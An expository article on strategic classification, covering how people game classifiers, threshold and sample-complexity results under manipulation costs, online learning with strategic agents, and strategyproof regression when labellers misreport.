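# Strategic machine learning: how people game classifiers, and why their interests differ from the designer's

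## What it means to game a classifier

Strategic machine learning is the study of prediction rules when people have a stake in the prediction. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans wants to know who will repay, while an applicant wants the loan whether or not the bank would be wise to grant it. If applicants know or can guess what raises their chances, some will change the attributes the bank measures, and the model may stop predicting well. Researchers treat this as a game between a principal and agents. The principal is the party that chooses the rule, such as a lender, a school or a public agency. The agents are the people or organisations that the rule is applied to or that supply its data, each acting in its own interest.

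### Features, labels and the books in the attic

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, usually two in this literature, accept and reject. Its inputs are features, which are measured attributes such as income, late payments or a test result. The principal wants to predict the true label, for instance whether an applicant is qualified, which nobody can observe at the time of the decision. So the principal collects past cases whose outcomes are now known (the training data) and runs an algorithm that searches a set of candidate rules for one that fits them. The most common method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the candidate with the lowest average error on those cases. The result is often a threshold classifier, which combines the features into one score and accepts everyone at or above a cut-off.

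A good fit to past cases is useful only if future cases resemble them, which machine learning normally assumes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory assumes a model's predictions do not affect the process generating the data. This assumption is harmless for many tasks, such as detecting tumours, which do not change shape in response to a hospital's software. People, however, react to predictions about them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast published with enough authority would alter the economic activity it was meant to predict.

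*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave the field its standard model, begins with an example from school admissions. Schools would like to admit children who will do well, and the number of books in the parents' home predicts that. But books are fairly cheap, so parents who learn that the number matters can buy many more and leave them unread.

The pattern in this story is real. In *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010) analysed surveys of more than 70,000 people in 27 nations. Children from homes with many books got three years more schooling than children from bookless homes, after allowing for the parents' education, occupation and class. Their explanation is that a home library indicates a way of life in which people read and talk about what they read. In their Australian data, where they could check,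 owning books and reading them had a correlation of 0.64, and only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. But these families bought books for their own reasons, and no respondent's answer affected a school place. Once a school awards places based on the number of books at home, the link between owning and reading can weaken, making that number less useful to the school.

Buying the unread books is gaming, which means changing features to get a better decision without changing the true label. Gaming need not involve fraud, and Hardt and colleagues define it as using methods that break no rule but bring an advantage nobody intended. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) mentions loan applicants who open or close cards and bank accounts to raise their credit scores, and *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) mentions job-seekers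 who tailor their CVs to the software that parses them. Parents who buy books and read them with their child, however, may really raise the child's prospects, which counts as improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the classical model excludes this possibility by holding the true label fixed.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. It holds that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply the law to prediction models. They work out how large an error a lender or insurer makes by using a model trained on clean historical data on people who know the model.

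Goodhart's law is a rather blunt guide to design. Some features are much harder to fake than others, so not every public classifier is useless, as the law taken literally would imply. Someone can fill an attic with books for a few hundred pounds, but a medical degree takes years. Strategic machine learning instead calculates the damage from how hard it is for agents to change their features and how much they gain by doing so. It belongs to a wider field, performative prediction, which covers every case where using a model changes the data, whether or not anyone intends the change. Drivers who fill a road after hearing that it is clear, for example, are not gaming anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that it does more than repackage Goodhart's law, since it aims to find models that work well on the very data they bring about.

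Many principals keep the rule secret, and credit scoring is the usual example. Hardt and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on secrecy. First, rules leak, and outsiders can often reconstruct them from who is accepted and who is rejected. Second, secrecy conflicts with transparency, which regulators sometimes require. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from trying to game the classifier. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* notes that agents who do not know the current rule will still act on their best guess.

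### Two routes of influence

The parents in the books example act after the school has settled on its rule, and they can change only their own child's file. An agent can also act before any rule exists by misreporting, which means supplying false training data to change the resulting model.

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives two examples of people who have reason to misreport the data a model relies on. Search companies hire people to rate how well web pages answer a query, then train a ranking model on the ratings. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the car maker first. A rater who prefers animals may give the car maker's site an unfairly low score to lift pages about the big cat, and a car enthusiast may respond with scores that are much too high. The fashion chain Zara predicts weekly demand partly from its store managers'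 requests. The managers' pay depends largely on their own shop's sales, and researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that a popular item would run short.

Unlike the parents, who each care about only one decision, these raters and managers care about the model itself or its output on the queries that matter to them, and each has to share influence over it with the others. The remedies therefore differ. A principal who has honest historical data and expects future applicants to alter their features, as in Hennessy and Goodhart, can correct for the alteration when choosing the rule. This correction doesn't help if the data were false to begin with, so Dekel and colleagues, who work with models that predict a number instead of a category, look for learning rules that give agents no reason to lie.

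### The game, with numbers

Feature changes are the more studied route, and nearly all the work on them starts from the three-step game in Hardt and colleagues.

1. The principal publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of features.
2. An agent with features *x* moves to features *y*, or stays put, and pays a manipulation cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The principal applies *f* to *y*.

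The agent's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). The principal's payoff is the share of people for whom the classifier's decision matches the true label of their original features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds.

The agent's best response is the choice of *y* that maximizes its payoff. An agent that the classifier already accepts changes nothing, while a rejected agent looks for the lowest-cost set of features that would be accepted. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so the rejected agent changes its features if the cost is below 2 and otherwise keeps them. The 2 only sets the unit in which the model measures costs.

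Manipulation cost can include lost benefits as well as money. For a household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100, the cost is the price of 50 books. For a spammer, it may be the lost benefit of a link to malicious software. Deleting the link takes a second, but the message no longer serves its purpose without it. Some recent papers list which changes each agent can make instead of assigning costs. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, an agent moves to an accepted set of features if one is within its reach.

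Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those who start at 5 or more are qualified. Each point an applicant adds to their score lowers their payoff by 1 and does not make them more qualified. Being accepted rather than rejected raises their payoff by 2.

On past data, from before anyone had a reason to manipulate, a cut-off of 5 makes no mistakes. Once the principal announces it, an applicant at 4 reaches the cut-off at a cost of 1 and comes out 1 ahead. For an applicant at 2, the cost would be 3, which is more than acceptance is worth, so that applicant doesn't move and is rejected. The dividing line is at 3, where cost and gain are equal. (Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does not move.) Everyone above 3 is accepted, which is 70% of applicants instead of 50%. The additional 20%, who started between 3 and 5, are unqualified, so the error rate rises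 from zero to 20%.

The principal also now sees an odd distribution of scores, with nobody between 3 and 5 and a fifth of all applicants at exactly 5. A principal who foresaw this could instead pick a strategy-robust cut-off, one chosen to be accurate after agents have responded.

All of this assumes that agents know the rule and their own costs, and that they calculate their best response correctly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* lists a disclosed rule and a rational, cost-efficient response as the usual assumptions of earlier work, and both are strong assumptions.

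### Neither noise nor sabotage

Machine learning researchers had ways to handle unreliable inputs before they considered incentives. One approach treats the errors as random, and another, adversarial learning, attributes them to an attacker who wants the classifier to fail. Strategic agents fit neither description, and the running example shows how much the difference matters.

With the cut-off still at 5 and scores shifting by at most 2 points, the error rate depends on how the scores move. Random noise, where each score is off by anything from −2 to +2 with equal likelihood, puts some unqualified people above the cut-off and some qualified people below it, for an error rate of 10%. Strategic agents produce an error rate of 20%, because every unqualified person within 2 points of the cut-off moves above it, while no qualified person moves below it. An attacker who could move any score by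 2 points would raise the same unqualified people above the cut-off and also push qualified people scoring between 5 and 7 below it, for an error rate of 40%.

The last two cases differ because of the qualified applicants. An attacker's interests are wholly opposed to the principal's, so each side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Hardt and colleagues reject that model for their purposes because there are almost always cases in which both sides should do well, such as when a good student gets into a good college. The two sides' interests conflict only over unqualified applicants. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* makes the same point formally. When a qualified agent manipulates its way to acceptance, the decision is correct and the principal has lost nothing.

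Preparing for the worst is a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know what agents want, but it makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained an image classifier to withstand an attacker who benefits from any mistake. It classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for a classifier with ordinary training. The researchers propose to recover part of that loss by using what the designer knows about the opponent's aims. For instance, a seller in an online market will try to make goods look better than they are, not worse.

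The principal can also discourage strategic manipulation by removing the incentive for it, because an agent who manipulates only when they benefit will stop when they no longer do. This doesn't work in the other two cases, since random error doesn't respond to incentives and a committed saboteur has no interest in being right. Dekel and colleagues note that earlier work on bad training data looked for algorithms that tolerate noise, whereas theirs are meant to discourage people from adding it.

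Whether real agents behave like the ones in the model is an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence can establish different things. A proof shows only what happens if agents have the costs and foresight assumed in the model. Tests with simulated agents add real data. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short posts from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. But a formula determined how the spammers would respond, so such a test can show that a method tolerates mistaken cost estimates, but not that real spammers follow the formula. Experiments with people can test how they actually behave, though usually for modest stakes, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that human manipulation departs substantially from the rational model. Records of deployed systems capture behaviour under real stakes and can reveal a cluster of scores just on the favourable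 side of a cut-off, like the one at 5 above, but it is often hard to tell from the records alone who moved the scores or whether the people being scored had also changed.

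## Choosing a classifier that expects to be gamed

The principal in the running example lost 20 points of accuracy by setting a cut-off of 5 as if nobody would react to it. A principal who knows how much applicants can change their features does better by working out their reaction beforehand. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied this approach to spam. An email provider commits to a filter, senders rewrite their messages with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the original, and the provider picks the filter that does best after the rewriting. The paper defined the solution of this game on the training messages alone, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined theirs on the whole population and so also had to show that a classifier fitted to a sample works on people outside it.

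### The strategic maximum

Let *h*(*x*) be the true label of an agent whose original features are *x*, and let Δ(*x*) be the features the agent shows after responding to the classifier *f*. In this notation the principal's payoff in the three-step game is

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

and the agent's is

*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

Since acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, an agent is accepted exactly when it can reach some accepted set of features at a cost of less than 2.

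The strategic maximum is the highest payoff that any classifier can give the principal once agents have responded to it:

OPT = max over *f* of Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

Computing the strategic maximum requires knowing the whole population, the true labels and the costs. A real principal sees only labelled examples from the population. Hardt and colleagues therefore ask for an algorithm that takes these examples and the cost function and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier whose accuracy is within a small margin ε of the strategic maximum.

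In the running example, where each added point costs 1, a cut-off of *t* admits every applicant who starts above *t* − 2. The principal wants to admit people from 5 upwards, so the right cut-off is 7. Applicants between 5 and 7 climb to 7, while those below 5 don't, because the climb would cost them more than 2. The error rate falls from 20% to zero, and the strategic maximum is 100%. Overcorrecting by one point is as bad as undercorrecting by one point. A cut-off of 6 admits the unqualified applicants between 4 and 5, and a cut-off of 8 rejects the qualified ones between 5 and 6, so each gets 10% of cases wrong.

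An applicant at exactly 5 would need 2 more points to reach the cut-off, which would cancel the benefit of being accepted. We assume that applicants who gain nothing by moving stay put, so the principal wrongly rejects this qualified person. If scores are continuously distributed, the probability of a score of exactly 5 is zero. If scores were whole numbers, this case would matter, and the right cut-off would be 6, because an applicant at 5 would need only 1 more point and would move, while an applicant at 4 would need 2 and would stay put.

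A fifth of all applicants still game their scores to reach the higher cut-off, but now those who do are all qualified. They bear the burden of the correction, not the principal.

The calculation also depends on the principal knowing the costs. If a point actually costs applicants 0.5, they can raise their scores by almost 4 points. A cut-off of 7 then admits everyone who starts above 3, and the error rate returns to 20%. If a point costs 2, they can raise their scores by only 1 point, and the principal wrongly rejects the 10% of applicants who start between 5 and 6. The 2016 paper's experiment with simulated spammers tests how well the method works when the principal has the costs wrong.

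### Costs that reduce the problem to one number

With a single score, the principal only has to choose a cut-off. Real classifiers use many features, and the number of ways to divide up the possible combinations is enormous. The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues covers a family of cost functions for which the choice still comes down to one number. They call a cost function separable if it has the form

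*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

Here *c*₂(*y*) is the cost of arriving at *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the amount subtracted for starting at *x*. In the simplest case *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same function, so each set of features has a single value and an agent's cost is the difference between two values, as with the household that buys 50 more books. Requiring every value of *c*₁ to also be a value of *c*₂ guarantees each agent at least one option with zero cost.

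Under such costs the principal loses nothing by using a simple threshold on *c*₂. The argument has four steps.

1. An agent who starts at *x* gets in exactly when some accepted *y* satisfies *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*) < 2.
2. Rearranged, the condition is *c*₁(*x*) > *c*₂(*y*) − 2. It is easiest to meet at the accepted *y* with the lowest price. If that lowest price is *s*, the agent gets in exactly when *c*₁(*x*) > *s* − 2.
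3. Nothing about *f* appears in this condition except *s*. Two classifiers with the same *s* therefore admit the same people, however different they look on paper.
4. The rule "accept every *y* with *c*₂(*y*) of at least *s*" has the same *s* as the original classifier. The principal can switch to it without changing a single outcome.

For example, suppose a school looks at marks in maths and literature, where each mark gained costs a pupil 1 and each mark given up saves 1. If the school accepts only pupils with exactly 6 in maths and 4 in literature, a pupil with 2 and 7 can change their marks to 6 and 4 at a net cost of 1. If getting in is worth 2 to each pupil, everyone whose marks add up to more than 8 gets in, so the rule is no more selective than asking for a total of 10.

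Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification*, point out that for any two sets of features, a separable cost function assigns zero cost to moving in at least one direction, which they find unrealistic. A student with 80 in maths and 95 in literature would have to work to look like one with 95 in maths and 80 in literature, and vice versa. Separable costs suit cases where features can be measured in a common unit, such as money or a spammer's revenue, better than cases where people are good at different things.

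### Finding the threshold from past cases

The principal still has to find *s* from data. The algorithm takes *m* past cases with unaltered features and known labels. For each case, it computes the highest threshold that would still let that person in, which is *c*₁(*x*) + 2, or the nearest value below it that *c*₂ takes. It also considers an infinite threshold, which admits nobody. Then it counts how many cases each threshold would misclassify after everyone had responded to it, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes.

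Suppose the principal in the running example has records of four past applicants, with scores of 3, 4.6, 5.2 and 7. Only the last two are qualified.

| Candidate cut-off | Scores it would let in | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, 4.6, 5.2, 7 | 2 |
| 6.6 | 4.6, 5.2, 7 | 1 |
| 7.2 | 5.2, 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Infinite | Nobody | 2 |

The algorithm picks 7.2, which would be wrong about 2% of the population, namely the applicants between 5 and 5.2. More data would bring it closer to 7. (The table counts an applicant who would pay exactly 2 as getting in. Hardt and colleagues avoid the issue in their proof by assuming that no cost is exactly 2.)

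Trying *m* + 1 candidates is enough, because the number of mistakes changes only when the threshold passes a point at which one of the past applicants would give up. What remains is to show that a threshold that does well on the sample also does well on the population. For a fixed target, it suffices that

2√(ln(*m* + 1)/*m*) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8*m*)) ≤ ε/8

The formula's constants are very conservative. It gives nearly 400,000 as the number of examples needed to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives the number needed to learn a threshold as a constant times log(1/δ)/ε², which is about 300 times that constant for the same margin and confidence.

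A stronger guarantee applies to principals who use the same data to predict more than one target. For example, a school board might collect records to predict academic success and later use them to recruit for the basketball team. If all the targets belong to a family that is learnable from a modest number of examples, then with high probability one sample is good enough for every target in the family at once.

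The algorithm is fast even when the true label follows a pattern that no efficient algorithm can learn, because it doesn't need to learn that pattern. It only has to match the best accuracy that any classifier can achieve once agents respond to it. Under separable costs, every classifier then acts as a threshold on *c*₁, because agents move across any finer distinctions the principal draws.

However, the strategic maximum can be low. Suppose a grant is meant for people who score between 3 and 6, and applicants can freely lower their scores. Without gaming, a classifier could be perfect. With gaming, everyone above 6 can drop into the accepted range, so the principal can only choose a point above which everyone gets in. Admitting everyone above 3 is wrong for 40% of people, while rejecting everyone is wrong for 30% and is the best option. The algorithm would quickly find this solution, which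 gives nothing to the people the grant was meant for.

### Several routes, and a hardness result

Agents often have more than one way to change a feature. A borrower might raise a credit score by paying down a card or by joining a relative's account, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Hardt and colleagues model this as the minimum of *k* separable cost functions, one for each route. An agent can get accepted if at least one route costs less than 2, so the principal needs a threshold for every route and accepts only agents whose features pass all the thresholds.

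The algorithm is the same as before, except that it tries every combination of candidate thresholds. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of routes, *k*, but the running time grows as *m* to the power *k*, where *m* is the number of past cases. With 1,000 past cases, there are about a million combinations for two routes and about 10¹⁵ for five.

In principle, this method covers any cost function on a finite set of features, since each is a minimum of separable ones, with one for each pair of starting point and destination. That makes *k* as large as the square of the number of possible feature sets, which is far too large in practice. The method remains usable when a few landmarks represent the whole space well, so that an agent's lowest-cost move is close to a route through two of them.

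For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result holds even if the cost is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct move. It also holds if the principal knows everyone's true label, so the difficulty is computational and more data would not help.

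The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three literals (a variable or its negation), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one literal true in every clause. Hardt and his co-authors turn any such formula into a population of agents. Every move costs either 1.5, which agents will pay, or 2.5, which they won't. The population has four parts:

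- **Pairs.** For every two clauses there is a group of qualified people.
- **The crowd.** One huge group of unqualified people can afford to copy the features of any pair group.
- **Literals.** For every literal in every clause there is a sizeable group of unqualified people.
- **Bridges.** For every two literals that come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, there is one person. The pair group for those two clauses can afford to copy this person, and so can the two literal groups.

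The principal wants to admit the pair groups, but accepting their own features would let in the crowd. The only way is to accept a bridge for each pair and let the group move there. Each bridge also lets in two literal groups, whose members are unqualified. The group sizes make this worthwhile only if the bridges keep letting in the same few literal groups. With *m* clauses (here *m* no longer counts examples), each pair group has 2*K* people and each literal group has *K*(*m* − 1 − 1/*m*), where *K* is a large number. Admitting all the pair groups gains *m*(*m* − 1)*K* correct decisions. If exactly *m* literal groups come in with them, the principal loses *m*(*m* − 1)*K* − *K*, for a net gain of *K*, less a small correction for the bridges, but one more literal group would wipe out that gain.

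To admit only *m* literal groups, the principal must choose one literal from each clause so that no two contradict each other, and such a choice solves the formula. So the principal can do better than rejecting everyone only if the formula has a solution, and anyone who could quickly find the best classifier could quickly solve 3SAT.

I would not read this as ruling out good classifiers for ordinary problems.

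The theorem concerns principals who want to get to within a margin of the strategic maximum, where that margin shrinks towards zero as the population grows. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could come within, say, one percentage point of the maximum. The population in the proof is also highly contrived.

A linear classifier weights the features and adds them up. How hard it is to fit one that anticipates gaming depends on how much agents differ in their costs and in how much they want to be accepted. Sundaram and colleagues study costs that depend only on the size and direction of the change. If everyone faces the same costs and values acceptance equally, and some linear classifier makes no errors after gaming, then fitting one to the training data takes polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard if agents can differ arbitrarily in how much they want to be accepted, or if each agent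 has their own cost function.

### How many examples gaming demands

Even with unlimited computing power, a principal needs enough data. Learning theory measures the richness of a set of candidate classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is a finite number *d*, a number of examples proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best in the set. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data gives such a guarantee.

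To apply this measure to gaming, Zhang and Conitzer replace costs with a manipulation graph, which has an arrow from *x* to *y* if an agent at *x* can pass for one at *y*. The graph loses no relevant information when decisions are yes-or-no, because it only matters whether a cost is less than the gain.

An example with three points shows how badly ordinary ERM can fail. Half the population is unqualified and starts at point 1, and the qualified half starts at point 2. People at point 1 can move to point 2, and people at point 2 can move to point 3, where nobody starts. ERM produces a rule that accepts point 2 and rejects point 1, which fits the original data perfectly. Everyone at point 1 then moves to point 2, so the rule accepts everyone and is wrong half the time. Accepting only point 3, the same approach as the cut-off of 7, would be right every time because only qualified people can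 get there.

Incentive-aware empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data after working out where each person would move in response to it. The amount of data it needs depends on the VC dimension of the effective classifiers. Each effective classifier accepts everyone the original classifier accepts, plus everyone who can reach an accepted point.

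Gaming can make the VC dimension much smaller. Suppose a bank selects customers by their savings, and customers can hide money but cannot invent it. Whichever balances the bank accepts, anyone with at least the lowest of them can get in, so every rule acts as a threshold and the VC dimension falls from infinity to 1. Sundaram and colleagues prove more generally that, under separable costs, the dimension is at most 2 for any set of classifiers, even if some agents would rather be rejected, as long as nobody is indifferent. Some workers without sick leave, for instance, preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test. The bound also helps explain why hard concepts were no obstacle in the 2016 model.

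A principal might prefer a classifier that gives nobody a reason to move. Zhang and Conitzer show that this doesn't reduce accuracy if anyone who can pass for *y* can also pass for whatever *y* can pass for. Hiding savings meets this condition, but the running example does not, because an applicant at 4 can reach 5.5 and one at 5.5 can reach 7, but the applicant at 4 can't reach 7. The cut-off of 7 in that example is accurate because it lets qualified people move, whereas a principal who insisted on no movement could do no better than accept everyone or reject everyone, and would be wrong about half of them.

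Gaming can also make learning harder. For linear classifiers with *d* features, Sundaram and colleagues find that if everyone has the same distance-based costs, the VC dimension, a measure of how much data learning requires, is at most *d* + 1, as it is without gaming. If costs differ from person to person, it can be infinite with only two features, though their proof gives each person a specially designed cost function.

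Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, limit the number of moves instead. If each agent has at most *k* possible moves, every learnable set of classifiers stays learnable, and the principal needs only about log *k* times as much data. If each borrower had 16 options rather than 2, the lender would need about four times as much data. This holds even if the principal sees only altered features. It can accept everyone during a trial period, which removes any reason to alter them, though this would be expensive for a lender.

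The limit on moves is essential. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set of classifiers on the number line that has VC dimension 1 but becomes unlearnable under a very simple rule for manipulation, in which every agent can move a fixed distance in either direction.

Suppose each group of whole numbers has its own classifier, which accepts one point just above each number in the group. The decimals of those points encode the group. The classifier for 1 and 3 accepts only 1.101 and 3.101, with a 1 in the first and third decimal places, and the classifier for 1 and 2 accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. No two classifiers accept a point in common, so without gaming the set of classifiers is about as simple as possible. But suppose agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on, and each can move by up to ⅓. Each agent can then reach any accepted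 point just above the whole number below it. The classifier for 1 and 3 therefore admits exactly the agents who start at 1⅓ and 3⅓, and the same holds for every other group. With gaming, the classifiers can label any number of these agents in every possible way.

This is consistent with the earlier results. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply because an agent on the number line has infinitely many possible moves. Results that assume a separable cost don't apply either, because moving in either direction has a positive cost, which makes the cost non-separable.

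Filmus and colleagues also show that learnability is restored if one fixed formula, with a finite number of adjustable parameters, describes the classifiers and another describes the possible moves. The formulas can use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and logical terms such as "there exists". Gaming adds one more "there exists" to the formula, because an agent is accepted if there exists a reachable point that the classifier accepts. Known results about such formulas show that the complexity stays finite. The condition covers linear and polynomial classifiers, decision trees and many neural networks, together with the usual measures of distance. The general theorem includes a constant of unknown size, but there are explicit bounds for narrower families. For a principal with an ordinary model, the negative result is mostly a warning that a simple model and simple costs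 don't guarantee learnability by themselves.

All this assumes that the principal knows which moves are possible. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, began the study of learning without that knowledge. They showed that small errors in the manipulation graph do little harm under a loss that also penalises a classifier for being open to manipulation. Cohen and colleagues let the principal choose from a list of possible graphs by watching how people move. Of the graphs that fit the observed moves, they pick the one with the fewest arrows, because a graph in which everyone can go everywhere fits any data.

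### Learning from one applicant at a time

A lender already in business can't always wait for a clean sample. In the online version of the problem, applicants arrive one by one, and the principal may change the classifier each time. The principal usually sees only the altered features and, afterwards, the true label. The theory allows any sequence of applicants, including the worst one an opponent could choose.

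Without gaming, a method called halving works well if one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The principal follows the majority vote of the candidates that have not yet made a mistake. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so with 1,000 candidates the principal makes at most about 10 mistakes.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that halving can keep making mistakes forever when agents are strategic. For example, a qualified applicant might be able to move to any of ten places, with ten candidate classifiers that each accept a different one. Any of the ten would get this applicant right, because the applicant would move to the place it accepts. But each place gets only one vote out of ten, so the majority rejects the applicant wherever they go. The principal can't eliminate any candidate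 after this mistake, since none of them was wrong, and will repeat it each time the same kind of applicant comes.

Their solution is to accept on a minority vote. If agents have at most Δ possible moves (Δ is a number here, not the response function), the principal accepts any features that at least 1 in Δ + 2 of the remaining candidate classifiers would accept. Every mistake eliminates at least that share of the candidates, which limits the total number of mistakes to (Δ + 2) ln *N* for *N* candidates. With ten moves and 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 83 mistakes instead of 10. No method without randomness can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1.

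Cohen and colleagues find that when the designer sees the original features in advance, the worst-case number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, rather than in proportion to it. A college that can look at grades from before the application season is in this position.

Random choice can also help a principal, and Ahmadi and colleagues find that it can work better when applicants see the chosen classifier before they respond. They measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed classifier. Average regret per applicant can shrink towards zero when applicants see the classifier, but in some cases it never does if they know only the probabilities. The paper's explanation is that openness lets the principal and the applicants cooperate against whoever is choosing the sequence. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner does better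 by hiding its random choice from the opponent for as long as possible. The result gives a principal a reason for transparency unrelated to regulation, although it rests on worst-case sequences that few lenders will face.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* shows that when a perfect classifier exists, randomness reduces mistakes over short runs, but over long runs it cannot improve on the lower bound for methods without randomness. When no perfect classifier exists, regret over *T* applicants and *N* candidate classifiers can be as low as √(*T* log *N*), up to a constant, which is the same rate as without gaming. Achieving that rate requires letting the principal use classifiers outside the candidate set. The paper's algorithm for the case with a perfect classifier uses one that accepts everybody in some rounds, because nobody then has a reason to alter anything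 and the principal sees people as they are.

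## Misreporting training data to change which model is chosen

The methods that anticipate gaming all learn from labels the principal can trust. A lender may not see an applicant's real finances, but it eventually finds out who repaid. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, the labels come from people with a stake in the result, such as the search raters who disagree about "Jaguar", and the principal has no later outcome to check them against.

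Each agent in this setting has an opinion about the right output for every input, such as the right score for every web page, and cares about some inputs more than others. The agent's loss is the average gap between the model's outputs and the agent's opinions, weighted by how much the agent cares about each input. The principal wants the model with the lowest loss averaged over all agents. It picks some inputs for each agent to label and fits a model to the labels.

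Unlike buying books, changing a label takes no money or effort. Nor is there a true label to check a report against, since a rater who thinks of the animal hasn't made a mistake. Only the prospect of ending up with a model they like less can deter agents from misreporting, so whether they report honestly depends largely on how the principal turns labels into a model.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

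Suppose two raters score the car maker's page and the model can give it only one score. The first thinks the score should be 2 and the second thinks 0. If the principal uses squared loss, which penalises the square of the distance to each label, the best fit is the average, 1. But if the first rater reports 4, the average becomes 2, which is what that rater wanted. The second can bring it back to 0 by reporting −4, and the first then has to report 8 to restore the 2. No pair of reports gives both raters the score they want, so the exaggeration stops only when one of them reaches the end of the scale.

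Absolute loss penalises the unsquared distance between the fit and each report, so the best single fit is a median. If three raters truthfully report 0, 2 and 3, the fit is 2. The third rater would prefer 3, but reporting 100 instead leaves the median at 2. Only a report below 2 would move the median, and it would move it further from 3.

Dekel and colleagues extend this from single numbers to any convex set of functions, such as the linear functions. A set is convex if every blend of two functions in it is also in it. If each agent cares about one input, ERM with absolute loss is group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another. The principal has to break ties between equally good fits by a fixed rule that favours the function that is smallest in a certain sense.

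The proof compares *f*, the function that best fits the coalition's true labels, with *g*, the function the principal gets when the coalition lies. Suppose no liar is worse off under *g*.

1. Replace each lie with the value that *g* takes at that agent's input. This makes *g* fit the reports even better, so the principal still chooses it.
2. Because no liar is worse off, each liar's true value lies on the same side of *f* as the lie does (unless *f* and *g* agree there). A small step from *f* towards *g* therefore brings the output closer to the truth and to the lie by the same amount.
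3. The small step can't reduce the total loss on the true labels, because *f* already had the lowest. By step 2, it can't reduce the total loss on the false labels either. Absolute loss is convex, so if a small step towards *g* gains nothing, going all the way gains nothing.
4. So *f* and *g* fit the false labels equally well. A similar comparison shows that the tie-break can't favour *g* over *f*, which means they are the same function.

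Any lie that changes the model must therefore hurt at least one of the liars. Step 2 works because a label's pull on the model does not depend on its distance from the model's prediction. Under squared loss, the pull grows with distance, so an agent can gain influence by exaggerating.

The converse covers every convex loss whose slope grows without limit. With such a loss, some set of opinions gives an agent a reason to lie, unless the available functions can match any combination of labels, in which case the agents have no conflict. A sufficiently extreme report can move the model's value past the one the agent wants, and since the model changes continuously with the report, a milder lie can produce exactly the value the agent wants.

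Flatter losses can also reward misreporting. If the loss is the square root of the distance and four agents have the values 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best constant is 2. The agent at 6 can report 4, which makes 4 the best constant and halves that agent's distance from the model. Neither theorem covers some losses, such as ln(1 + *e*^*d*) for a distance *d*, which curves upwards but has a slope that never exceeds 1.

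### Agents with several points

Real raters score many pages, and absolute loss no longer protects the principal from misreporting when one agent supplies several labels. In an example from the 2010 paper, the model must be a constant, one agent has the labels 1, 1 and 0, and the other has 0, 0 and 1. The honest data contain three 0s and three 1s, and the tie-break picks 0, which is wrong on two of the first agent's three points. If that agent reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1, which is wrong on only one of its true labels.

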